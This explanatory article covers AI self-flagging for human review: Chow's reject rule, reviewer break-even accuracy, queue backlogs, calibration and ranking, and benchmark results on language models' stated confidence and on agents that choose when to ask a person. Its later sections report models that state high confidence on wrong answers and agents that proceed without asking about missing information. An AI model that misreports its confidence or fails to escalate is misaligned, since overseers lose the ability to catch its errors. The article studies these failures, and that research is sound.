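# Human review queues driven by AI self-flagging and how they fail

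## How a model sends cases to human reviewers, and where this can fail

Organisations with more cases than their staff can handle often let a machine-learning model decide most of them and keep a small staff for the rest. Banks do this with card payments, social networks with posts, and hospitals with scans. The model gives each case a score. If the score falls on one side of a chosen threshold, the model's answer stands unchecked; otherwise, the case joins a review queue to wait for a human decision. This is called self-flagging because the model's own output, rather than a person, marks cases for review.

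Models usually decide which cases go to human reviewers because there are too many for people to review them all. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) quotes Facebook's figures for the spring of 2023, when it had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts a month for each reviewer. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) describes the same division of labour in fraud detection, moderation and radiology, where software settles the clear cases and specialists take the doubtful ones. Technical papers use several verbs for passing a case to a person ("reject", "abstain", "defer", "escalate"), but the plain one is "refer".

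Reviewers see only the cases the model sends them, so when the model gets a case wrong and scores it as safe, no reviewer opens it. These unflagged confident errors do not appear in the reviewers' records, however careful the reviewers are.

### Low confidence, high risk and fixed rules

Systems in use refer cases on low confidence, on high risk or on a fixed rule, and these pick out different cases.

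A confidence score is a model's numerical estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) describes the standard selective classifier as a classifier, a function that scores each of its answers, and a threshold below which the system withholds the answer. The score is often the probability that the classifier assigns to its top answer.

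A risk score is a model's estimate of how likely a case is to be harmful, fraudulent or diseased. Suppose a fraud model scores three payments at 2%, 50% and 97%. It is 98% confident that the first is honest and 97% confident that the third is fraud, so it is unsure only about the second. A queue based on low confidence receives the 50% payment, while software blocks the 97% payment automatically. A queue based on high risk starts with the 97% payment. If that payment is actually honest, a human reviews it only if the queue is based on risk. Neither queue catches a fraudulent payment that scores 2%.

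Risk and confidence scores are easy to confuse, partly because authors use the terms differently. Wang and Rachev use "risk score" to mean the chance that the model is wrong, which is the inverse of a confidence score. Many systems also derive one score from the other. In the content moderation practice that Lykouris and Weng describe, for example, the model estimates how harmful a post is. Software removes posts above an upper threshold, leaves up posts below a lower one, and sends those in between to people. The system thus uses a harm score to identify the posts it is unsure about.

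A fixed rule, written by a person in advance, refers every case of a certain kind to reviewers, such as every transfer above a set sum or every patient under a certain age. The rule does not depend on the model's score, so it can catch a case that the model gets confidently wrong, but it only covers dangers that somebody anticipated.

Whatever the signal, it can determine whether anyone reviews a case, how many people review it (for instance, one reader where there used to be two), or only the order in which people review cases. Changing only the order seems the mildest of these as long as reviewers finish the queue, since every case then reaches a person.

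### Chow's rule: when to refer

The theory is older than most of the technology. In 1957 C. K. Chow, then at the Burroughs Corporation, asked when a machine that reads numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents should decline to read a character. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), edited by Ashok Agrawala, reprints that paper and a second one from 1970. Chow assigned a penalty to every outcome. A correct reading has the lowest penalty, a rejected character has a higher one because somebody has to rescan or inspect it, and a misread character has the highest. Chow wrote that the penalty for a misreading is usually far higher than for a rejection, because designers worry most about errors that nobody detects.

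In the 1970 version the machine rejects a character when the probability of its best guess falls below 1 − t, where

t = (cost of rejecting − cost of a correct answer) ÷ (cost of an error − cost of a correct answer).

If a correct answer carries no penalty, t is the penalty for a review divided by the penalty for an error. When the penalty for an error is five times that for a review, t is 0.2 and the model should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that, with this same threshold, probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

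Chow proved that no other rule gives fewer errors for the same share of rejected cases. The 1970 paper also shows that at a threshold of t, rejecting a few more cases removes errors at a rate of t per case. This rate falls as more cases are referred, so the first referrals are the most useful. If a system already refers every case below 90% confidence, the next case has about a one in ten chance of being wrong, so the machine would have been right on roughly nine in ten additional referrals.

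Chow treated a rejection as a fixed cost. Human reviewers make mistakes too, and a fuller rule has to charge for them. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, write the comparison out. In its simplest form, where all errors cost the same, let r be the chance that the model is wrong on a case, L the cost of a wrong decision, c the cost of one review and a the reviewer's accuracy. The system should refer the case when

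r × L > c + (1 − a) × L.

The left side is the expected loss from letting the model decide. The right side is the cost of the review plus the expected loss from the reviewer's own errors. Dividing by L gives r > c/L + (1 − a). With a perfect reviewer and c/L at 0.2, this gives the same 80% threshold as before. With a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, the model should refer only cases where its confidence is below 70%. The model should therefore send fewer cases to a less accurate reviewer.

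When some errors are much worse than others, the threshold for sending a case to a reviewer should depend on what the model predicted. Yu and colleagues test their rule on a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon on a given day. They assign a penalty of 100 to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to a review, and stress that these values are illustrative. With a perfect reviewer, the system should refer a "safe" prediction when its chance of error passes 1%, and a "too warm" prediction only when it passes 33%. Putting a 90% accurate reviewer into the same formula raises the threshold for "safe" predictions only slightly, to about 1.4%, but means the system should never refer an alarm. Checking an alarm can avoid a penalty of 3 at most, while a reviewer who is wrong one time in ten will sometimes overrule a correct alarm and incur the penalty of 100.

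### Calibration, and why order matters more

All of this assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are right. If answers given at 95% confidence are right only 80% of the time, a 90% threshold lets through cases with a 20% chance of error, twice the risk it was meant to allow. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for the different classes.

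The effects of miscalibration are also hard to detect. Chow derived a formula that gives the error rate from the rejection rates alone. A manager can similarly estimate the number of errors among unreviewed cases by adding up the model's stated chances of error on them. If the model is overconfident, this estimate is too low, and there are no human decisions on those cases to correct it. The direct way to measure the errors is an audit in which people review a sample of the cases the model did not flag.

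Engineers often respond by recalibrating, which means rescaling the scores so that cases scored at 90% are right about 90% of the time. Rabanser and Papernot find that this helps less than people expect, because the common methods stretch or squeeze the scale but rarely change which cases rank as least certain. Rescaling changes how many cases go to people if the system refers everything below a fixed score, but a team that takes the 1,000 least certain cases each day still gets almost exactly the same ones. That team needs a better ranking, which Rabanser and Papernot get from scores that use richer information about each case or combine several models. The quality of current models' rankings varies a great deal from task to task.

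### A worked example

A hypothetical model decides 10,000 cases a day and gets 500 of them wrong. The 1,000 cases it is least confident about contain 300 of the errors. The organisation refers those 1,000 cases to human reviewers, and the other 200 errors go out unflagged.

The reviewers are right 90% of the time on any case, so they get 100 of the 1,000 cases they review wrong. With the 200 errors the model didn't flag, that makes 300 errors for the day, compared with 500 without review. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the model's, they correct 270 of the model's 300 errors in the reviewed cases and replace 70 of its 700 correct answers with wrong ones, which leaves 200 fewer errors overall.

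Doubling the number of referred cases, and the review staff with it, may not reduce errors. Suppose the 2,000 cases the model is least confident about contain 400 of the errors. Only 100 errors now go unflagged, but reviewers who are 90% right get 200 of the 2,000 wrong, so the total is still 300. On the second thousand cases, the reviewers correct 90 errors but introduce 90 new ones.

This assumes that the reviewers stay as accurate as they were. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, note that most methods for deciding which cases to refer treat human accuracy as constant, although psychologists have long known that attention and accuracy decline over long or repetitive work. They cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when about 50 is typical. One case is weak evidence of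 the size of the effect, and the fatigue curves in their experiments are simulated, so the drop in accuracy used here is only an assumption. If the same staff has to handle the extra cases and its accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, it gets 300 of the 2,000 cases wrong, and the day's total rises to 400 errors.

| Arrangement | Unflagged errors | Reviewer errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 500 | 0 | 500 |
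| 1,000 cases referred, reviewers 90% right | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| 2,000 cases referred, reviewers 90% right | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| 2,000 cases referred, reviewers 85% right | 100 | 300 | 400 |

The two arrangements that end with 300 errors differ in how many of those errors a reviewer saw and approved, which is 100 with 1,000 referrals and 200 with 2,000. No person saw the rest. An organisation that measures itself only by the quality of its reviewers' decisions would count half as many errors with the smaller queue, and might conclude that it was twice as good.

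The result also depends heavily on which cases the model flags. A random 1,000 cases would contain about 50 errors. Reviewers who are right 90% of the time would make 100 errors on those cases, raising the day's total from 500 to 550. If the model ranked its mistakes perfectly, all 500 would be among its 500 least confident answers. The same reviewers would then check half as many cases and leave 50 errors in total.

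Audits take little work in comparison. The 9,000 unflagged cases contain 200 errors, a rate of 2.2%, so a random check of 450 should turn up about ten, if the auditors recognise them. If an overconfident model stated an average confidence of 99% on these cases, a manager who trusted it would expect 90 errors, and the audit would show that the true number is more than twice that.

### The break-even point for reviewers

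The example contains a general condition. Suppose the model refers N cases and would have got e of them wrong. Reviewers with accuracy a get N × (1 − a) of them wrong. Nothing changes for the other cases. Review therefore lowers the number of errors only if N × (1 − a) is smaller than e, which is the same as

a > 1 − e/N.

The right side is the model's own accuracy on the referred cases. Reviewers have to be more accurate than the model on these cases, where it does worst, but not overall. In the example, the model is 95% accurate over the whole day and the reviewers only 90%, yet they help because the model is only 70% accurate on the first 1,000 referred cases. On the second thousand, the model is 90% accurate, the same as the reviewers, so the extra referrals brought no improvement.

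As a model improves, this condition gets harder to meet. Suppose a new version cuts the errors among the 1,000 referred cases from 300 to 80. The same reviewers, at 90% accuracy, would still leave 100 errors, so review would now add 20 errors where it used to remove 200, even though nobody had changed the review process.

Yu and colleagues checked the condition in their river study. Their model was right on 92.7% of all test days and on 93.05% of the days their system referred, so review should raise accuracy only if reviewers do better than 93.05% on the referred days. Overall accuracy fell to 91.3% with simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time, and rose to 93.6% with reviewers who were right 95% of the time. The simulation gave reviewers the same error rate on every case, but real people presumably do worse on cases that are hard for everyone, which are the ones a good flagging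 system sends them. An organisation should therefore measure reviewer accuracy on referred cases, not on a general sample.

The referred days in that study were no harder than the average day. Because each missed warm day cost 100 units, the system referred large numbers of "safe" predictions that were almost certainly correct. Referral could therefore lower costs while increasing errors. When Yu and colleagues set reviewer accuracy at 70% and adjusted the rule for it, overall accuracy dropped to 84.2%, far below what the model achieved alone, but average cost fell from about 2.6 units a day without review to about 1.6. Whether those reviewers were worth having depends on whether the 100-to-3 cost ratio is right, and nobody had measured it.

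### What a full queue does

In practice, referred cases wait for a reviewer, a delay the discussion so far has ignored. The wait does not grow in proportion to the load.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, start from a standard result of queueing theory. The average wait before a review begins is the product of three factors: the share of capacity in use divided by the share left free, a measure of how much review times vary, and the average review time. If review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones, the middle factor equals one. Adding the time of the review itself then gives a very short formula:

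average time in the system = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals).

The formula assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, reviewers work through them in order, no case drops out, and the whole team acts like one very fast reviewer. With twenty people working in parallel, each review takes twenty times as long as the formula assumes, so the results below are too low for a quiet day, but they correctly show how the wait behaves as the team approaches its limit.

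Suppose a team can clear 1,100 cases in an eight-hour day. With 1,000 arrivals a day, a case spends an average of 1/100 of a day in the system, or just under five minutes, and about ten cases are waiting or under review at any moment. With 1,090 arrivals, the average time is 1/10 of a day, or 48 minutes, with 109 cases in the system. A 9% increase in work makes the delay ten times longer. The delay is longer still if review times vary more than the exponential assumption allows, and they may well do so because the cases referred to reviewers tend to be awkward ones.

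With 1,200 arrivals the formula no longer applies, because there is no stable average. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) instead calculates the next period's backlog as the current backlog plus new work minus capacity, with a minimum of zero. Here the backlog grows by 100 cases a day. After twenty working days, 2,000 cases are waiting, and a new one will wait nearly two days. Delays also continue after a short surge ends. Five days at 1,200 leave a backlog of 500, and if arrivals then drop back to 1,000, the team needs another five days to clear it.

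If reviewers take the highest-ranked cases first and 100 more arrive each day than they can handle, the lowest-ranked cases are never reviewed. A ranking meant only to set the order of review then also determines which cases get reviewed. For many cases, review also becomes less useful the longer they wait. In Lykouris and Weng's model, a reviewer can act on a post only for a limited period after it appears, because a harmful post has already done its damage once it stops circulating.

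Organisations can hire more reviewers, refer fewer cases, or spend less time on each case. Wang and Rachev prove that, in their mathematical model, the optimal policy refers fewer cases as the backlog grows, because every case added to the queue delays all those behind it. A fixed threshold, however, doesn't adjust to the backlog. Lykouris and Weng note that both arrivals and staffing fluctuate on real platforms, so a fixed threshold overfills the queue at busy times and lets mistakes through at quiet times, when idle reviewers could have caught them. But if the threshold moves with the backlog, the same case may get a human decision on Tuesday and none on Friday, only because the backlog has changed.

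*Flow-by-Flow* instead proposes capping reviewers' daily workload. The organisation plots reviewers' error rates against their daily workload, using records of missed defects, wrong approvals and later reversals, and keeps the load below the point where errors start to rise. It then plants known errors from time to time to check that the limit still holds. This protects the quality of each review, but somebody still has to decide what happens to the cases above the cap.

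### The flag, the queue and the reviewer

This arrangement can fail in three places, and the flag is the easiest to overlook. In *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) distinguish ambiguous cases, which lie close to the boundary between two answers, from novel ones, which lie far from anything in the model's training data. A confidence score is meant to measure ambiguity, so a novel case can receive an unjustifiably high score because it lies far from the boundary. This is the danger of distribution shift, when a model receives cases that differ from those it was built on. When Yu and colleagues applied their model to ten other river stations, it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days, while Chow's rule, which uses the model's stated confidence, referred 8% to 36%. The model may not learn from such mistakes either. As Lykouris and Weng observe, reviewers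 label only the cases they receive, so the new training data contain little about the errors the flag missed.

The review queue can fail even when the model flags cases correctly. Wang and Rachev point out that a model that starts to degrade needs more human checking at the same time as all of its referrals are competing for the same reviewers. They show that once the combination of case arrivals and model degradation passes a certain point, no referral policy can keep both the errors and the queue under control.

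Finally, a reviewer may receive the right case in time and still judge it wrongly. Fatigue is one cause, and workload is another. Bartolucci and Vivo argue that when many cases are waiting, even a rational reviewer checks fewer of the model's outputs, and checks them less thoroughly, because time spent on one case delays the rest. A third cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or the absence of one, against other evidence. A radiologist may agree with a mark on a scan that she would not have made herself, or look less closely at a scan with no mark. The break-even calculation treats the reviewer's accuracy as a separate number that the organisation can measure. If the flag changes the reviewer's judgement, accuracy measured without the flag is the wrong number to use.

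## Tests of whether models know when they are wrong

Self-flagging depends on a model being less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. Researchers test this by running the model on cases with known answers, ranking the cases by confidence and seeing where the mistakes fall. When the cases resemble the training data, mistakes usually fall near the bottom of the ranking, where a review queue would catch them. Mistakes near the top are confident errors that go unflagged.

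### Why some wrong answers get high confidence

One cause is training that rewards a definite answer. Suppose a language model gets one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" always scores zero, so training favours the guess. The confidence the model states with its guess doesn't affect the score. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, used this scoring to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that need several steps of reasoning. Afterwards, its average stated confidence was 100% on correct answers and 98% on wrong ones.

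A classifier also fits every input into the classes it already has. A model that sorts eye photographs into "glaucoma" and "healthy" divides all its probability between those two labels, whatever the photograph shows. If an eye has another disease but none of the features the model associates with glaucoma, the model labels it healthy with high confidence. This is one way the novel cases that Ruggieri and Pugnana describe get high scores.

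Wrong labels in the training data do damage when they are consistent. If annotators split evenly on how to label a kind of case, the model learns a probability near 50% and refers such cases to a human. If they nearly always make the same mistake, such as marking a faint fracture as normal, the model learns to give the wrong answer with high confidence. Test data labeled by the same annotators won't reveal the mistake, because it will count the wrong answer as correct.

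Other errors occur because a model relies on a feature that usually accompanies the right answer. Stanford AI Lab gives the example of pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid that doctors often treat by putting a drain in the chest, so most X-rays with an effusion also show a drain, and most X-rays without an effusion don't. A model can score well by detecting drains, but it will then tend to miss effusions in untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. When a screening model scores a cancer as low risk, the error could have any of these causes, and the score doesn't show which.

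### Reading a risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve plots risk, the share of the model's decisions that are wrong, against coverage, the share of cases it decides alone. To draw the curve, a researcher sorts the test cases from most to least confident, then calculates the error rate for the top case, the top two, the top three and so on. At the right-hand end, the model decides every case, so the curve shows its ordinary error rate. Moving left means referring more cases to people. If the model reliably tends to be less confident when it is wrong, the curve falls steadily towards the left.

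Suppose two models each decide ten cases and get two wrong. Model A is least confident about its two errors. Model B is least confident about one of its errors and most confident about the other.

| Coverage | Risk, model A | Risk, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 11% | 11% |
| 80% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 20% |
| 20% | 0% | 50% |

An organisation that refers one case in ten to human reviewers would see no difference between model A and model B. If it refers half of the cases, model A makes no errors on the rest, while model B is wrong as often as it would be with no referrals.

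Researchers often reduce the curve to the area underneath it, which is the average risk over all levels of coverage. A more accurate model gets a smaller area even if its ranking is poor, so many papers also report the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Model A has an AUROC of 1, the maximum, and Model B has an AUROC of 0.5, which is what random scores would give.

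A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence scores don't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. If it assigns 80% confidence to each of ten cases and gets eight right, it is perfectly calibrated, but the scores can't be used to choose which cases to refer. A badly calibrated model can still separate its errors perfectly, for example by assigning 60% to every correct answer and 55% to every wrong one, because a threshold can be set between the two numbers. Luo and colleagues found a milder version of this when they trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B with a reward for calibration and another with a reward for ranking. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 5 points for the calibrated copy and 24 for the other. But on the tenth of questions where each copy was most confident, the calibrated one was right 53.5% of the time and the other 66%.

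### Familiar data, where confidence often works

If a model that is 80% accurate perfectly ranked its answers by how likely they were to be correct, it could decide 80% of cases without error. Rabanser and Papernot measure how far real models fall short of this and trace the gap to five sources: cases whose true answer is uncertain, models too weak for the task, poor ranking, too few test cases, and a remainder from imperfect training or distribution shift.

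To see how much of the gap came from ranking, the researchers trained a second network to predict the first one's mistakes from its internal features. If the second network predicts them better than the first model's confidence score does, the score leaves out useful information. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the second network did almost no better than the confidence score, so the score was already about as good as it could be. The second network's advantage was much larger when there were 100 classes or when the task was to tell car models apart. Averaging the probabilities of five separately trained networks removed most of that advantage.

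Rabanser and Papernot also tested a small language model, the four-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, on a broad set of exam questions, using the probability of the first word of its answer as the confidence score. The area between its curve and the ideal one was 0.107 overall, but only 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest. Some of this difference follows from how they sorted the questions, which was by how far people and language models agreed on them, so "noisy" partly means "hard for language models". Still, the near-perfect ranking on the easiest quarter is good evidence for a queue based on confidence in an organisation whose cases are mostly routine and resemble the training data.

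### Unfamiliar images

Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, tested how well referral works when the images change. They used 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of them showing glaucoma, and compared seven methods built on the same type of network. Five of the methods estimate a classifier's uncertainty about each image and refer the image if that uncertainty is above a threshold. The simplest uses the classifier's probability, and the other four measure how much the answer varies across ten slightly different versions of the network. The remaining two methods learn when to refer by treating "refer" as an extra answer that the model can give, with a set penalty.

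They judged each method by its balanced accuracy on the images it kept. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity, the share of glaucoma cases caught, and specificity, the share of healthy eyes cleared. Plain accuracy would be misleading here because a model that called every eye healthy would be right 97% of the time. Before any referral, the ensemble of ten networks ranked glaucoma risk best overall but caught only 49% of the glaucoma cases.

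On photographs like those in the training data, balanced accuracy rose with the number of referrals for three of the uncertainty methods, including the plain probability. It fell steadily for a fourth, which switches off random parts of the network on each pass. The two learned methods improved at first, but one got worse after referring about 15% of images and the other after about 40%. All the uncertainty methods were overconfident, and their scores were so tightly clustered near zero that a small change of threshold sometimes sent every image to a person.

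Wundram and Baumgartner then damaged the test images. Blurring made little difference to most methods, but with added noise only two of the seven still referred the right images. One of the learned methods consistently referred images that it would have classified correctly. They also tried photographs from a camera not used for the training data, but none of the models classified these well enough for a meaningful test of referral. The study favours uncertainty scores over learned referral, though it used one dataset and only two learned methods. The change of camera was the hardest test, so the results on blurred and noisy images offer little reassurance to a hospital that replaces its camera.

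A cancer detector's curve also moved further from the ideal when Rabanser and Papernot tested it on tissue images from a hospital outside the training data. On ordinary photographs, the gap grew as they damaged the images more severely.

Shift can also happen gradually, as the world changes after a model is trained. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves that raising the confidence threshold never lowers accuracy if, and only if, no band of confidence scores is more accurate than the scores above it. Doku then tested systems that predict film ratings. One confidence signal was the number of past ratings available, which works when the problem is a lack of data, as with a new user. But a user may have hundreds of old ratings that no longer reflect their taste. When Doku trained on older ratings and tested on later ones, accuracy fell at three points as the threshold rose, the same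 number as with random referral. With signals based on disagreement between models, or on how recent the data were, accuracy fell at only one or two points.

### Groups for which referral doesn't help

A curve for all cases together can hide a group for which the ranking fails. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, a 2021 paper by Erik Jones, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues that Stanford AI Lab summarises, showed this with five datasets in which a misleading feature usually gives the right answer. They included chest X-rays with drains, toxic comments and photographs of celebrities sorted by hair colour. As the models referred more cases, average accuracy on the rest rose reliably in all five datasets. Accuracy in the worst-off group fell in the celebrity photographs. In the X-rays, the comments and a set of bird photographs, it sometimes fell, and it never rose by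 more than 10 points before the models were referring so many cases that the results became noisy. It rose slowly in the fifth dataset, which tests whether one sentence follows from another.

Their mathematical analysis explains why. It places each prediction on a line, with confident correct answers far to the right, confident errors far to the left and unsure answers in the middle, which referral removes. If a group's predictions form a bell curve centred on the right, more correct answers than errors remain, and the proportion of correct answers rises as the threshold gets stricter. If the model is wrong on most of the group, the curve is centred on the left, and removing the middle leaves mainly confident errors. For a wide class of distributions, the dividing line is an accuracy of 50%, so referral helps most where the model is already good.

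Jones and colleagues chose data with strong misleading features and selected X-rays that strengthened the link with drains further, so the effect may be smaller in an ordinary hospital. Their best remedy was to train the underlying model for equal accuracy across groups before adding referral, but that requires someone to know which groups matter and label them in the training data.

The later glaucoma study shows a different problem with groups. One of its learned methods referred mostly eyes with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly, which Wundram and Baumgartner call a shortcut. A queue like that would give the sickest patients more human attention but leave the model's mistakes on the other patients unreviewed.

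### Four confidence signals from language models

A language model can produce a confidence score in several ways. It writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each candidate token, so the probability of the answer's tokens can serve as the score. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies often don't give customers access to these probabilities, and that training on human feedback can distort them. Another method asks the same question several times and counts how often the answers agree. This costs several times as much, and if a misleading feature causes the same error every time, the answers will agree but be wrong. The cheapest method is to ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 along with its answer.

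Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, tend to write more on questions they get wrong, so the length of the working is another signal of error. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Fail Fast, or Ask*, used it to choose which of 500 very hard maths questions to refer to a human. When they referred the 7.5% of questions with the longest working, Qwen3 235B's error rate on the rest fell from about 3% to about 1%. For DeepSeek R1, accuracy rose from 94% to 97% with 20% referred, and most of the gain came from the first 7.5%. OpenAI's o3 did not improve, perhaps because OpenAI had optimised how long it reasons.

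These are small numbers. An error rate of 2.8% on 500 questions is 14 errors, and by the published rates roughly nine of them were among the 38 or so questions that Qwen3 referred. That is a very good ranking, but the model was still right on about three-quarters of the questions it referred. To improve on its answers, reviewers would need to be right more than 75% of the time on some of the hardest problems in the set. Zellinger and Thomson assume that the human expert is always right.

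### Confidence stated in words

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested stated confidence in 15 models with 200 multiple-choice questions, which they kept private so that no model could have trained on them. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model that states 90% scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower is better. Somebody who guesses among four options and always states 25% would average 0.1875.

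Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as a human volunteer who scored 0.105 with internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than the guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the worst at 0.367, stated either about 25% or more than 80% on nearly every question. One volunteer is weak evidence about people in general, but the models differ enough to matter to anyone choosing between them.

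Some of the questions were impossible to answer from memory, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. On these, the models mostly stated 25%, as they should. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested models on a wider range of unanswerable questions. According to ffrench-Constant and colleagues, it found that extra training in reasoning can make models worse at declining to answer and lead them to invent answers confidently. In *ConfidenceBench*, letting GPT-5 reason for longer improved its score from 0.141 at the low setting to about 0.12 at the two higher ones. The findings are compatible because the first concerns how developers train a model, while the second concerns how long a finished model works on a question.

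The Brier score mixes accuracy, calibration and ranking, and a review queue depends mostly on ranking. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) measured how well the stated confidence of several of the smaller commercial models ranked correct answers above wrong ones on maths questions. The AUROC was 0.58 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.64 for GPT-5 mini and 0.69 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all closer to chance (0.5) than to a perfect ranking (1). A model trained specifically to estimate confidence reached 0.88, though its training used the same kind of question.

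*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested how well successive GPT, Claude and Gemini models judged whether a text was faithful to its source article. Asking for a confidence score made models from before 2025 less accurate, but generally did not reduce the accuracy of later flagship models. The later models' stated confidence also matched their accuracy more closely, though this does not mean they were right whenever they were confident.

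*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) shows how much a model's stated confidence can differ from its accuracy. On a chart-reading quiz, GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6-sol was right on 97% of the questions and Gemini-3.1-Pro on 84%. Sánchez also gave six flagship models 41 questions about financial documents. With only the relevant documents in the folder, their accuracy ranged from 83% to 89%. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents, it ranged from 68% to 81%, and Sánchez reports that stated confidence was the same whether an answer was right or wrong. The exact accuracy figures depend on an automatic grader, and an audit found that some of the paper's conclusions were sensitive to how the grader worked.

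### Training models to rank their own mistakes

If rewarding only correct answers causes overconfidence, a different reward might reduce it. Luo and colleagues had the model answer questions in batches and weighted each answer by its confidence rank within the batch. In a batch of ten, the weights run from 0.1 for the least confident answer to about 2.9 for the most confident. The model gains the weight for a right answer and loses it for a wrong one, so the most confident errors bring the largest penalties. After this training, average confidence was 89% on correct answers and 52% on wrong ones, compared with 100% and 98% for the model trained on correctness alone.

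The improvement carried over to unfamiliar subjects but was smaller there. Training on correctness alone did harm. On other questions, a model trained this way on maths was right 46.4% of the time in its most confident tenth of answers and 46.7% in its most confident half, so its confidence no longer helped in choosing which answers to refer for human review.

Luo and colleagues also simulated a medical use. Their models got 57% to 59% of medical exam questions right overall, and they looked for a confidence threshold above which at least 75% of answers would be correct. The model trained on correctness missed that target even when only answers stated at 100% confidence were kept. The model trained for calibration met it on the questions used to set the threshold but reached only 72.2% on new ones. The model trained for ranking reached 78.9%.

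The method's advantage in this test is based on very few answers. Of 1,273 questions, the ranking model kept 38 (3%) and got 30 right, while the calibrated model kept 18 and got 13 right. These results are too close to tell the methods apart. Both models would have sent at least 97% of the questions to a doctor. The models were small, and Luo and colleagues expect a stronger model to keep more questions.

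### Agents that choose when to ask

Software agents carry out tasks in many steps and can often send a question to a person along the way. The model makes this referral itself, with no threshold that an operator can adjust.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or muddled three to five pieces of essential information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. An agent could get the missing information by asking a simulated colleague a specific question. When given all the information in advance, four leading models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to notice the gaps and ask, they solved between 5% (GPT-5.3-Codex) and 39% (Claude Opus 4.6). On the programming tasks, they solved 67% to 85% with all the information and 1% to 9% when they had to ask for it.

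These pass rates exaggerate the problem somewhat, because an agent has to find every gap to pass. An agent that notices 80% of gaps would find all four in a task only about 41% of the time. The share of gaps that the agents asked about is a fairer measure, but it was still low, at 14% to 61% on the database tasks and at most 37% on the programming tasks. The GPT models usually started work without noticing that anything was missing, which is similar to giving a wrong answer confidently and not flagging it.

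DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, studied simpler decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or whether a comment is toxic. They told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, then asked each model whether to act on its prediction or refer the case. From the answers, they worked out the accuracy at which each model would refer half of its cases. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. An organisation that switched from one to the other could therefore greatly change the size of its review queue without changing any settings.

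They also removed the accuracy figure and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its referrals. The estimate was too high in 66% of the combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimate of 80% against a true accuracy of 78%, but a moderation team that relied on the average would have missed that it overestimated itself by as much as 27 points on some comments. On some loan decisions, it underestimated itself by as much as 38 points.

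Instructions and training can change when a model refers a case to a human. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini that an error cost four times as much as a referral and gave it more time to reason. The share of cases in which it made the cheaper choice rose from 65% to 87%. Further training brought another model, Qwen3.5-9B, to almost 100%, even on a type of decision absent from its training. But in all these tests, the prompt stated how accurate the prediction was likely to be. Without that figure, the trained Qwen model made up its own estimates and its score dropped to about 84%. It had learned to compare costs correctly, but an organisation would still need to give it a reliable estimate of accuracy.

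### The cost of catching the remaining errors

An organisation can always catch more errors by raising the confidence level below which cases are sent for review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent figures on how much review this requires. They ran 16 AI agents on 750 audits of patient records, such as checking whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan, and used each agent's stated confidence to decide which audits a clinician should check. The last column of the table shows the share of audits each agent had to send to a clinician to meet a 76% reliability target.

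| Agent | Accuracy, all audits | Accuracy, most confident half | AUROC | Share referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 83.1% | 0.68 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 83.7% | 0.68 | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 79.2% | 0.60 | 39% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 79.8% | 0.71 | 62% |
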